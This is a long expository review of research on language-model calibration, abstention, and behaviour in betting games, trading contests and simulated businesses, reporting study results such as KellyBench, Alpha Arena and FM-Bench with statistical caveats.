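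When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, answering made sense only above 89% confidence. Mentioning the penalty in the prompt made little difference. Models averaged −3.66 points per question on GPQA without the warning and −3.47 with it, both worse than the zero they would have scored by declining every question.

Splitting the task into three separate prompts worked better. The model answered the question in the first, gave its confidence in that answer in the second, and decided whether to submit it, given the payoffs, in the third. The average score rose to −1.31, and GPT-4o's rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Models calculated expected values far more often when the decision had a separate prompt. Listing the three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit.

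The same was true of the two reasoning models in the study. With the 8-point penalty, o3-mini scored −1.74 when the prompt stated the payoffs and −0.52 with separate prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 improved from −1.41 to −0.23. All four scores are still worse than declining every question. Separate prompts can make a model use its confidence, but they cannot correct confidence that is inaccurate.

Wu and colleagues found that models were better calibrated when the second prompt showed them only the letter they had chosen rather than their full reasoning, and that this usually led to higher scores. Seeing a written argument for an answer seems to make a model more confident that the answer is right. This resembles the behavior of the Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked on problems they would fail.

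Telling the models about the payoffs slightly lowered their scores when the penalty for errors was small. With 8 points for a right answer and a loss of 1 for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options gains 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 = 1.25 points on average, but the models still declined some questions. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### People are overconfident too, but less so

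*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people and five models on the same kind of yes-or-no reasoning questions. An algorithm generated the questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. People answered 66% correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly, an overestimate of 4 points. The models' overestimates ranged from 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 points for GPT-3.5.

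The more capable models here were less overconfident because they were right more often. All five models were about equally confident, whatever their accuracy, so the stronger models' accuracy came closer to their confidence. On harder questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy could widen again.

The models' stated confidence did help predict their accuracy. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in stated confidence. If such a model is right 85% of the time when it states 100% confidence, it is right only about 60% of the time when it states 90%. People's accuracy fell by only about 5 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, and those who thought they were guessing were right 54% of the time. Users of these two models could therefore treat any stated confidence below 100% as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

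In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw a model's answer, and could then revise their own. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by roughly 6 or 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw how confident the model was, which did not make them significantly more accurate. Sun and colleagues point out that this added overconfidence can leave people worse off when they decide how much to invest, because they put more into ventures that are less likely to succeed than they think.

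### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." This makes L zero, so the threshold L/(1 + L) is also zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because their training and evaluation reward it, much as an exam without penalties rewards a student who fills in every blank.

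The same team's *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) reviews popular benchmarks and finds that the vast majority score answers as simply right or wrong. Developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so it ranks below o4-mini when models are ranked by accuracy.

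Reasoning training often has the same structure. A checker tests the model's final answer to a mathematics or programming problem and rewards the model only if the answer passes, so the model never gains by declining. This may be why the reasoning models in the coding experiments were no better at predicting their failures. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, tests whether models decline questions that are unanswerable or leave out necessary information. Consistent with this explanation, training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining such questions on average. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

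Some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling rules recur constantly in the training data, but a stranger's birthday may appear once or not at all, and a model can't infer it from patterns. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the rate of false statements about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Making the model larger does not remove this limit, although later training can teach it to decline to answer.

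Greater knowledge can make it harder for a model to judge when to decline a question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with some Māori has to judge whether it has enough to answer.

Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because all the developers face the same benchmarks but their models behave very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 declined or only partly answered about 35 of every 100 questions, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. A developer that cares about avoiding wrong answers can evidently train against the incentive and accept a lower accuracy ranking.

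### Penalties and rewards for calibration

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answered each SimpleQA question in two separate attempts, then judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. With Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who adopted the method would get a lower score on an ordinary benchmark.

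Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question, for example that an error loses 3 points or, equivalently, that declining earns 75% of full credit. Under either rule, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high, without lowering its score in either case. With the scoring stated, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy, presumably because it now guessed when the stated scoring favored guessing. The researchers also report that the asking-twice method, otherwise a disadvantage, becomes an advantage when penalties are stated.

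Penalizing wrong answers changes how tests are scored, and it improves models only if developers train towards the new scores. The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 when the benchmark appeared in November 2025 to 44 on the same version less than a year later. Some of that gain comes from extra knowledge, and we cannot tell how much of the rest is due to the penalty.

Developers can also put calibration into the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

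c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term, known as the Brier score, is a penalty for misplaced confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.16 if it states 80% confidence, and 0.25 if it states 50%. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model gets a higher reward for finding a good answer than for being honest about a poor one.

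In the experiments, ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while the combined reward made it much better with no real loss of accuracy. The improvement also held for kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

For decisions under risk, this approach has an advantage over training with a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty of 1 teaches a model to decline to answer when its confidence is below 50%, a threshold that is too low for a question about drug doses and too high for a brainstorm. If the model instead states an accurate probability, the user can choose the penalty for an error, L, and compare the probability with L/(1 + L). Accurate probabilities matter even more when the stake can vary, because overconfidence then also leads to bets that are too large.

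## Do models keep to sound rules when they bet repeatedly?

Language models often fail to follow a sound betting rule when they set their own stakes and see the results. In a slot-machine game where players lose money on average, six small or older models almost never went bankrupt with a fixed $10 stake. When they could choose the stake, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games. In a simulated season of football betting, all five leading models of early 2026 lost money on average, and three lost everything at least once.

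Most of the gambles so far were single choices. In a sequence of bets, a player also has to decide how much to stake, when to stop and what to do after a loss.

### A slot machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave each model $100 and let it bet on a slot machine. They use "addiction" to mean patterns of choice like those clinicians look for in problem gamblers, not a craving. Each spin has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a dollar staked returns 90 cents on average, and any risk-neutral or risk-averse player does best to stop at once.

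In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. Each model played 1,600 games of each kind, spread over 32 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stakes | Bankrupt, free stakes | Total staked per game, free stakes | Average loss, free stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $570 | $60 |
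| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $177 | $27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $128 | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $483 | $52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $82 | $7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $182 | $17 |

The bankruptcy rates in the first column are near zero partly because the models stopped early, after two to nine rounds on average. A player who has $100 and bets $10 a round can't go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds.

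A model's bankruptcy rate is also different from its average loss, which is roughly 10% of the total staked, however the model divides that total into bets. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost almost twice as much money as Gemini but went bankrupt less than half as often, because it made many smaller bets. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came on the first bet of the game.

The table shows no trend with capability. Gemma 2 9B, one of the two small open models, went bankrupt least often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the newest of the six, went bankrupt in almost half its games. None of the six was a leading model even when the study first appeared. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the conditions that lead models to bankruptcy, but little about whether stronger models would avoid it.

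Many prompts left out the odds, so a model could not always work out that the game was a losing one, but this explains only a little of the result. Each prompt contained up to five optional additions, two of which gave the payout and the chance of winning. In the four models that Lee and colleagues analysed, prompts with both figures led to bankruptcy 5 to 8 percentage points less often than other prompts with the same number of additions. The number of additions mattered much more. When models could choose their stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59.0% with all five.

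### Playing towards a target

One of the additions asked the model to set itself a target. Lee and colleagues studied the effect of this request in a second game, where the model could leave with its money or choose one of three gambles that lose on average. In the version for the open models, the safest gamble had a 50% chance of paying 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of paying 9 times the stake. Both return 90 cents on the dollar on average, so a preference between them reflects an attitude to risk.

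Asking for a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. Telling models to maximise the reward had no such effect. Nearly all the increase came from the four commercial models, whose rate rose by 24.5 percentage points on average. The rate in the two open models rose by 2 points, which could be chance.

A target can make risky play rational because it changes what the outcomes are worth. Suppose a player at the slot machine has $100 and cares only about reaching $300. Stopping early is then a mistake, and large bets are better than small ones. A single $100 bet succeeds 30% of the time, while betting $10 at a time until reaching $300 or going broke succeeds less than 9% of the time, because the player makes many more bets at unfavorable odds.

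The models' behaviour does not fit this defence well. When the prompt asked them to set a target, they openly raised it during play in 25% to 37% of games, and a player whose target keeps rising has no fixed point at which to stop. Some targets were attempts to recover losses. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku had $66 left and wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100, the amount it had started with.

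### Choosing again after a loss

Models that choose their own stakes can also make larger bets, which could explain the slot-machine results without any fault in how the models reacted to losses. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave three commercial models the same maximum bet in both conditions. The models had to bet the maximum every time in one condition and could bet any amount up to it in the other.

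When the maximum bet was $70, letting the models bet less raised the bankruptcy rate from 0% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini, from 2% to 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 20% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average gap was between 7 and 45 percentage points at each of the four maximums tested.

Part of the gap arose because the GPT models often turned down large fixed bets. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of the games with a fixed $70 stake. Gemini's result is more informative because Gemini played every game in both conditions. With free stakes, it bet less at a time ($48 instead of $65 on average) but played for 5.9 rounds instead of 2.9. The prompt also mattered. These results come from prompts with all five additions, and with none of them, neither GPT model went bankrupt in either condition.

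A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time.

| Who sets the stake? | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 18% | $68 | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $37 | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $31 | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31 | 15.1 |

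Bankruptcy became common only when the model could choose a new stake after each result. Bet size does not explain this, since models that chose once staked slightly more on average than those that chose every round. But more than half of the models that chose once stopped at the first loss. When Llama could choose each round, it always bet again, staking a total of about $490 per game, with an expected loss of about $49.

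Chasing losses means betting again, or betting more, to win back lost money. When models could choose their stakes, the share of the balance they bet rose by 58% after a single loss, across all six models. Some rise is automatic, because a $10 bet is 10% of $100 but 11% of the $90 left after losing it. With fixed stakes, the share rose by 10%, about as much as this effect would produce. A 58% rise is equivalent to betting $10 out of $100, then about $14 out of $90. The models therefore raised their stakes after losing, but in the Llama experiment, continuing to play was the larger problem.

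Some models also appeared to have false beliefs about the machine. After three losses, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that they suggested "a potential cold streak", although each spin is independent of the last. Such a belief could lead to the same bets as a habit of chasing losses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### An instruction that helps

Lee and colleagues then told five models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately would maximise expected value. When the models could choose stakes of up to $70, this cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to 0% and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt with or without the instruction.

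This result is useful for anyone who deploys such a model, but it is weak evidence that the models can apply the rule themselves, because the instruction also included the answer. Llama's result is the most worrying, because it lost everything in nearly half of its games despite being told that it should stop.

Imitation seems to explain little of the behaviour. Lee and colleagues added a worked example to the prompt, showing a player who either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. Only one of six tests on commercial models showed a clear difference. In that test, Gemini could choose its stakes, and it went bankrupt in 52% of games after the bold example and 21% after the cautious one. The examples contained an arithmetic error that made the bold player look somewhat more successful than it was.

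### A season of football bets

In the slot-machine game, a model that knows the odds only has to stop betting. KellyBench, which the London start-up General Reasoning released in April 2026, is much harder because the agent has to estimate the odds and find bets worth taking. It is named after the Kelly formula for setting stakes.

Agents bet on matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They were told to grow their bankroll as much as possible over the long term. They received past results, player statistics, line-ups and bookmakers' odds, and wrote their own programs to predict matches. After each matchday, they learned the results and received new data. A full season took 500 to 1,000 actions, such as running a program or placing a bet.

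An agent had to place at least one bet before moving on to the next matchday, but the stake could be a penny. An agent that found no good bets could therefore finish with almost all of its money.

General Reasoning ran each of five models five times at its maximum reasoning setting. It also worked with experts from betting funds to draw up 45 criteria, such as whether the agent adjusts for newly promoted teams, and scored the models' strategies on them. The table shows the change in bankroll over the season and the strategy score as a percentage of the maximum.

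| Model | Average result | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 12.7% |

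Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 is small enough to be chance. (Press reports such as Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) describe an earlier version with eight models and fewer runs, so their figures differ.)

For comparison, a person with two years' experience of building football models spent a week on the task and made 5.1%, with a strategy score of 73.1%. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. A well-known statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%, which is better than three of the five language models. These results cover a single season. The profit does not prove skill, because the person who made it placed only 39 bets and, by their own estimates, the strategy would lose money 38% of the time.

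General capability does not predict these results well. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the factual questions in the previous section and was among the most cautious models at poker. But here it placed the most bets, an average of 360 per season, and lost everything in three runs.

Three different faults contributed to the losses: inaccurate forecasts, stakes that were too large, and plans that the agents did not carry out.

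### Forecasts worse than the odds

At odds of 8.0, a winning £1 bet returns £8, so the bet breaks even if it wins 12.5% of the time. Bookmakers set odds slightly lower than the true chances would justify, and in KellyBench this margin was about 5%. If the odds are otherwise accurate, the agent loses about 5p on average for every pound it stakes, whichever team it picks. To make a profit, the agent needs forecasts that beat the odds by more than the margin.

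On the bets they placed, all five models on average gave what happened a lower probability than the odds implied. The typical shortfall was about 2% for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and about 8% for Kimi K2.5.

Newly promoted teams caused many of the errors. In one run, the program that Opus 4.6 had written gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. If the program's estimate were right, each £1 staked would return an average of 0.401 × £8 = £3.21, so the bet looked very profitable. Opus staked about 8% of its bankroll on it and a further 5% on two other outcomes of the same match, and lost all three bets.

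The staking rule was sound in this case. Opus estimated a 40.1% chance of winning, for which the Kelly formula gives a stake of 32% of the bankroll at these odds, and it cautiously staked a quarter of that. The mistake was in the estimate. If the bookmaker's 12.5% was right, the correct stake was zero. The run ended close to even because Opus later rebuilt its program to account for the bookmakers' odds.

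In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams. One GLM-5 agent noticed that its data contained no Premier League matches for Luton Town and stopped betting on Luton, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams. Opus sometimes recognised that an apparent bargain was implausible but followed its program anyway. This was partly due to the instructions. The models might remember the real results, so General Reasoning required them to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban them from betting if they relied on intuition.

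### Stakes that were too large

An agent's total loss depends on how much it bets as well as how much its poor forecasts lose per pound bet. Suppose an agent has no advantage over the odds and places 200 bets in a season. If each bet is 2% of its current bankroll, the 5% margin costs it about 18% of its money on average. If each bet is 5%, the margin costs it about 40%. A lack of forecasting skill alone could therefore explain losses like those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, but the heavier losses also required larger or more frequent bets.

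In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent had no principled way of setting stakes. One Gemini agent placed thirteen bets on the second matchday, staking 38% of its bankroll in total. Another loosened its criteria until it was accepting bets that, by its own estimates, would lose 10% on average.

A player who bets a fixed fraction of the current bankroll, one bet at a time, never reaches zero. The six runs that ended at zero must therefore have involved minimum stakes, several bets at once, or a departure from that rule.

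GPT-5.4 discussed the Kelly formula at length but then used simpler rules, typically staking 4% to 8% of the bankroll, and still had the best average result. In one run it concluded that it could not beat the odds and made penny bets on 60% of matchdays. Those bets were close to the Kelly stake for a bettor without an advantage, which is zero.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

In 7 of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 coded the formula correctly but repeatedly misformatted its commands. One malformed command placed 98% of its remaining bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton. The bet looks like extreme risk-seeking in the betting record, but the agent did not choose it.

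Agents also failed to act on their own diagnoses. In three reports, one GLM-5 agent correctly blamed its losses on a fixed 25% probability for draws and an exaggerated home advantage, but it changed neither. In 8 of the runs, the agent declared the task finished before the season ended, and one Kimi agent did so 39 times.

Agents that kept updating their programs with new results lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those that made no such changes. The stronger models did most of the updating, so the difference may be due as much to the model as to the updating.

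General Reasoning considers poor forecasting the main cause of the losses. The results partly support this, because the models with the worst forecasts also lost the most. But forecasting can't be fully separated from staking, since an agent that overestimates its advantage also bets more. Execution errors add to the losses from both.

Better instructions helped with all three. When General Reasoning gave Opus 4.6 the criteria used to score strategies, its score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers on football prediction and betting did not improve its results. This suggests that the agent benefited more from being told which steps mattered than from extra reading, though with so few runs, some of this could be luck.

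### Better forecasters since then

The newest models in these KellyBench results are GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and AI forecasting has continued to improve. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was about 20 points.

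More accurate forecasts should prevent errors like the one about Burnley, but they would not necessarily produce a profit, because matching good human forecasters is easier than beating bookmakers' odds by more than 5%. An agent that could match those forecasters but not beat the odds by that margin should still stake as little as the rules allow.

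## Do stronger models earn more in markets and simulated businesses?

No contest in live markets has yet shown that generally stronger models earn more, but most of these contests lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to separate skill from luck. Simulated businesses allow longer and repeated tests. In these tests, capability seems to help a model stay in business, but it poorly predicts which of the leading models will earn the most.

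### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade for 17 days. The contest, Alpha Arena, used cryptocurrency futures, which let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. Leverage let the models take positions up to 20 times as large as the money behind them. At 20 times, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out that money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, every model received the same prices and technical indicators every two or three minutes, and no news.

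Qwen3 Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31%, Grok 4 lost 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 57% and GPT-5 lost 63%. Together the six lost 28% of their money. Qwen3 Max was also the only model that Nof1 did not run with reasoning at its highest setting, but one season is no evidence that reasoning hurts returns.

A trade that Nof1 describes shows how much depended on the models' beliefs. With about $10,260 in its account, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin and reported 72% confidence. It planned to sell after a rise of 2.8% or a fall of 1.5%, for a gain of about $1,840 or a loss of about $1,030. Before fees, the trade was worth making if its chance of success was above 36%. It succeeded within 16 hours. But Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that all six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades. At a 30% chance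 of success, this trade would lose about $170 on average. The comparison is rough because the win rates cover trades with many different targets, but it suggests the same overconfidence that models showed about coding tasks.

Nof1 ran a second round from late November 2025, with eight models trading tokens that track US technology stocks. Each model traded under four sets of instructions, with a separate $10,000 account for each set. Only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit, and together the accounts lost about a third of their money, according to a Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor. Grok 4.20 got the best result when it could see its rivals' standings. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

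The next season had not begun as of November 27, 2026, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场* (2026), a Chinese overview of the contest. Nof1 plans to make that season longer, let models search the web and reason for longer, and test its own models.

### What a few weeks of returns can show

On October 27, about halfway through the first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compared the contest with a program that traded the same currencies at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by then. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true figure is probably lower because the models were trading the same few currencies, so their results were not independent, but a winner like this is still unremarkable. By the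 end of the season, both leaders had lost most of their gains.

The Sharpe ratio helps show how long a trading record must be to be useful. It is the average return above what cash would earn, divided by the standard deviation of returns, and is usually stated per year. A trader who sustained a ratio of 1 would be very good. Over T years, a trader with a ratio of S has an expected gain S × √T standard deviations above zero. For S = 1 and 17 days, that is √(17/365), or about 0.22. If returns follow a normal distribution, the chances of finishing ahead are as follows:

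| Length of record | Very good trader (ratio of 1) | Trader with no skill (ratio of 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 59% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 63% | 50% |
| 1 year | 84% | 50% |
| 4 years | 98% | 50% |

A very good trader would therefore lose money in about two out of five seasons as short as Alpha Arena's first. Ranking several traders is even harder, because the differences between them are smaller than the difference between a skilled trader and an unskilled one.

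Leverage magnifies the effects of skill and luck equally, so it makes the results look more decisive without solving this problem. Qwen3 Max took the largest positions of the six models and came first, but the same positions could have put it last if prices had moved differently.

News about only the winners of trading contests would also make the typical model look much more profitable than it is. The blog Flat Circle, which the Bloomberg report cites, followed 11 trading contests between AI models. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

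### Ten models trading currencies

HKU Business School ran a somewhat longer contest, Agentic Trader, starting in April 2026. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded for six weeks on live prices, mainly in currencies but also in precious metals and a stock index. They had the same tools and leverage limits, and the researchers prescribed no strategy.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports returns from +9.9% for Qwen3.5 Plus to −15.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well, GLM and GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, and MiniMax and Claude Opus 4.6 had substantial losses. Kimi had the best return according to one passage of the announcement, but Qwen's is the highest figure stated. The researchers say this ranking does not fully match the results of their earlier reasoning tests.

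The models also differed in leverage, number of trades and drawdown, which is the largest fall from a previous peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, which limited both its gains and its losses. DeepSeek, Opus 4.6 and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok 4.1 Fast made about 200.

These measures are more informative than the ranking because a model that repeatedly takes large positions will probably keep doing so unless someone changes its instructions, while a six-week profit is a poor guide to next year's. Nof1 likewise found that differences in position size and trading frequency persisted across its trial runs, while the rankings changed. These habits are not fixed across tasks, however, as GPT-5.4 was the boldest model at poker but among the more cautious traders here.

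DeepSeek's ranking also differed between the two contests, with its model second in Alpha Arena and last in Hong Kong. Alibaba came first in both, but with different models trading different assets, and two wins are weak evidence of skill.

### General ability and returns

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) compared 21 models over 50 days of live prices. It measured general ability by score on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The models' ranking by this score had almost no correlation with their ranking by returns on US stocks (0.05), and a negative correlation on Polymarket (−0.38), a site where people bet on events.

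With only 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.5 for stocks and from about −0.7 to +0.1 for Polymarket. Neither result rules out a modest benefit from capability. Returns in the two markets were also barely correlated, as one would expect if they mostly reflected luck or if the markets required different skills.

Luck would hide even a strong relationship between capability and trading results. Suppose capability completely determined trading skill, and the models' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 50 days, chance moves a measured annualized Sharpe ratio by more than 2, so the expected correlation between capability and results would be only about 0.2. The correlation would be somewhat higher if the models held similar portfolios, because they would share some of the luck.

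Other tests have had similar results. *TraderBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 between models' scores on professional tasks and on simulated trading, and 0.16 for cryptocurrency trading alone. Even with 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.36 would run from about −0.1 to +0.7. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had high average scores on general benchmarks but earned less than the S&P 500's 4.3% over seven weeks of live stock trading.

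Longer reasoning has no clear effect either. *The Price of Thought* (2026) compared a low level of reasoning with a baseline in several models, using prices alone or prices with news. For the DeepSeek and GPT models, all comparisons were inconclusive. The largest estimated benefit, for DeepSeek with prices alone, had a 95% interval more than four times as wide as the estimate.

Stronger models may do better at research than at trading. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine leading models wrote stock-picking programs for the Chinese market. The models could test their programs on data from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then ran one final program from each model, unchanged, on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model known to have taken part, scored highest, but no program beat a portfolio that simply held every stock in equal amounts. The score also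 reflects the quality and variety of the signals a program uses, so ranking first does not mean that GPT-6 Astra's program would be very profitable.

Similarly, accurate forecasts don't always lead to profit. The Bloomberg report describes a test in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time, and its organiser says models tend to improve with each release. But a correct forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it. As models get better at reading company reports, other traders can use them too, so the advantage may disappear.

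### Remembered prices and rising markets

Researchers could get longer records by letting models trade on historical prices, but a model that seems to predict a crash may only be remembering it. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 2022 without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero.

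News can also reveal the future if researchers match it to prices only by date. Many tests do this, so a headline published five minutes after the market closed counts as known at the close. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.07% when it could act only after publication.

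In Wang's own test, the models could not see a headline before its publication time, and some runs disguised the companies and dates. Six models traded 56 large US stocks through a crash and rebound in 2020, a falling market in 2022 and a rising one in 2026. Wang then estimated how much each portfolio would have earned just from its exposure to the overall market and to broad styles, such as growth investing. The remainder, which investors call alpha, could reflect skill in picking stocks.

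None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and the stocks the models chose did no better than random stocks from the same sector. The models bought stocks with good news, but the two models tested without headlines earned just as much. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random variation ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. Models run only once each could therefore easily end up in the reverse order.

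Wang tested small and mid-size models, such as Llama 3.2 3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't rule out skill in the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that a contest has to separate skill from market exposure, because in a rising market a model that simply holds more stocks will look better than one that holds cash.

Instructions can greatly change this exposure. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points, and its largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. The share in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs.

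The evidence from Alpha Arena is weaker. *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student paper by Lu, reports that the same DeepSeek model lost about half its money under Nof1's basic instructions and gained about 7% under instructions that stressed preserving capital. Each set of instructions was tested on only one account, so the difference could be due to the instructions, luck or both. Nof1 did find that small changes to the prompt altered how models traded. Several models also misread price data listed from newest to oldest, despite a note explaining the order.

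### Twenty years of running a football club

Simulations avoid some of these problems, because researchers can repeat them and make them as long as they like. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each manage an invented football club for 20 seasons. The models bought and sold players, negotiated contracts and invested in facilities, and the club's board could fire them. Each of the 340 to 400 decision points began a new conversation, so a model's only record of its earlier plans was its own notebook.

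The models saw only scouts' estimates of a player's ability, which had a lasting bias. They therefore had to judge values and probabilities as well as choose between options. The final score combines the logarithms of honours won, growth in the club's value and the value of its players.

Each model played three solo runs against 15 clubs controlled by simple programs, and then all the models played in one shared league. The table shows nine of the 15.

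| Model | Average solo score | Solo rank | Shared-league rank | Tokens used, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 1 | 1 | 24 million |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 2 | 9 | 87 million |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 3 | 10 | 28 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 4 | 6 | 62 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 9 | 3 | 194 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.8 | 11 | 8 | 39 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0 | 12 | 12 | 31 million |
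| MiniMax M3 | 68.4 | 14 | 7 | 74 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 15 | 14 | 86 million |

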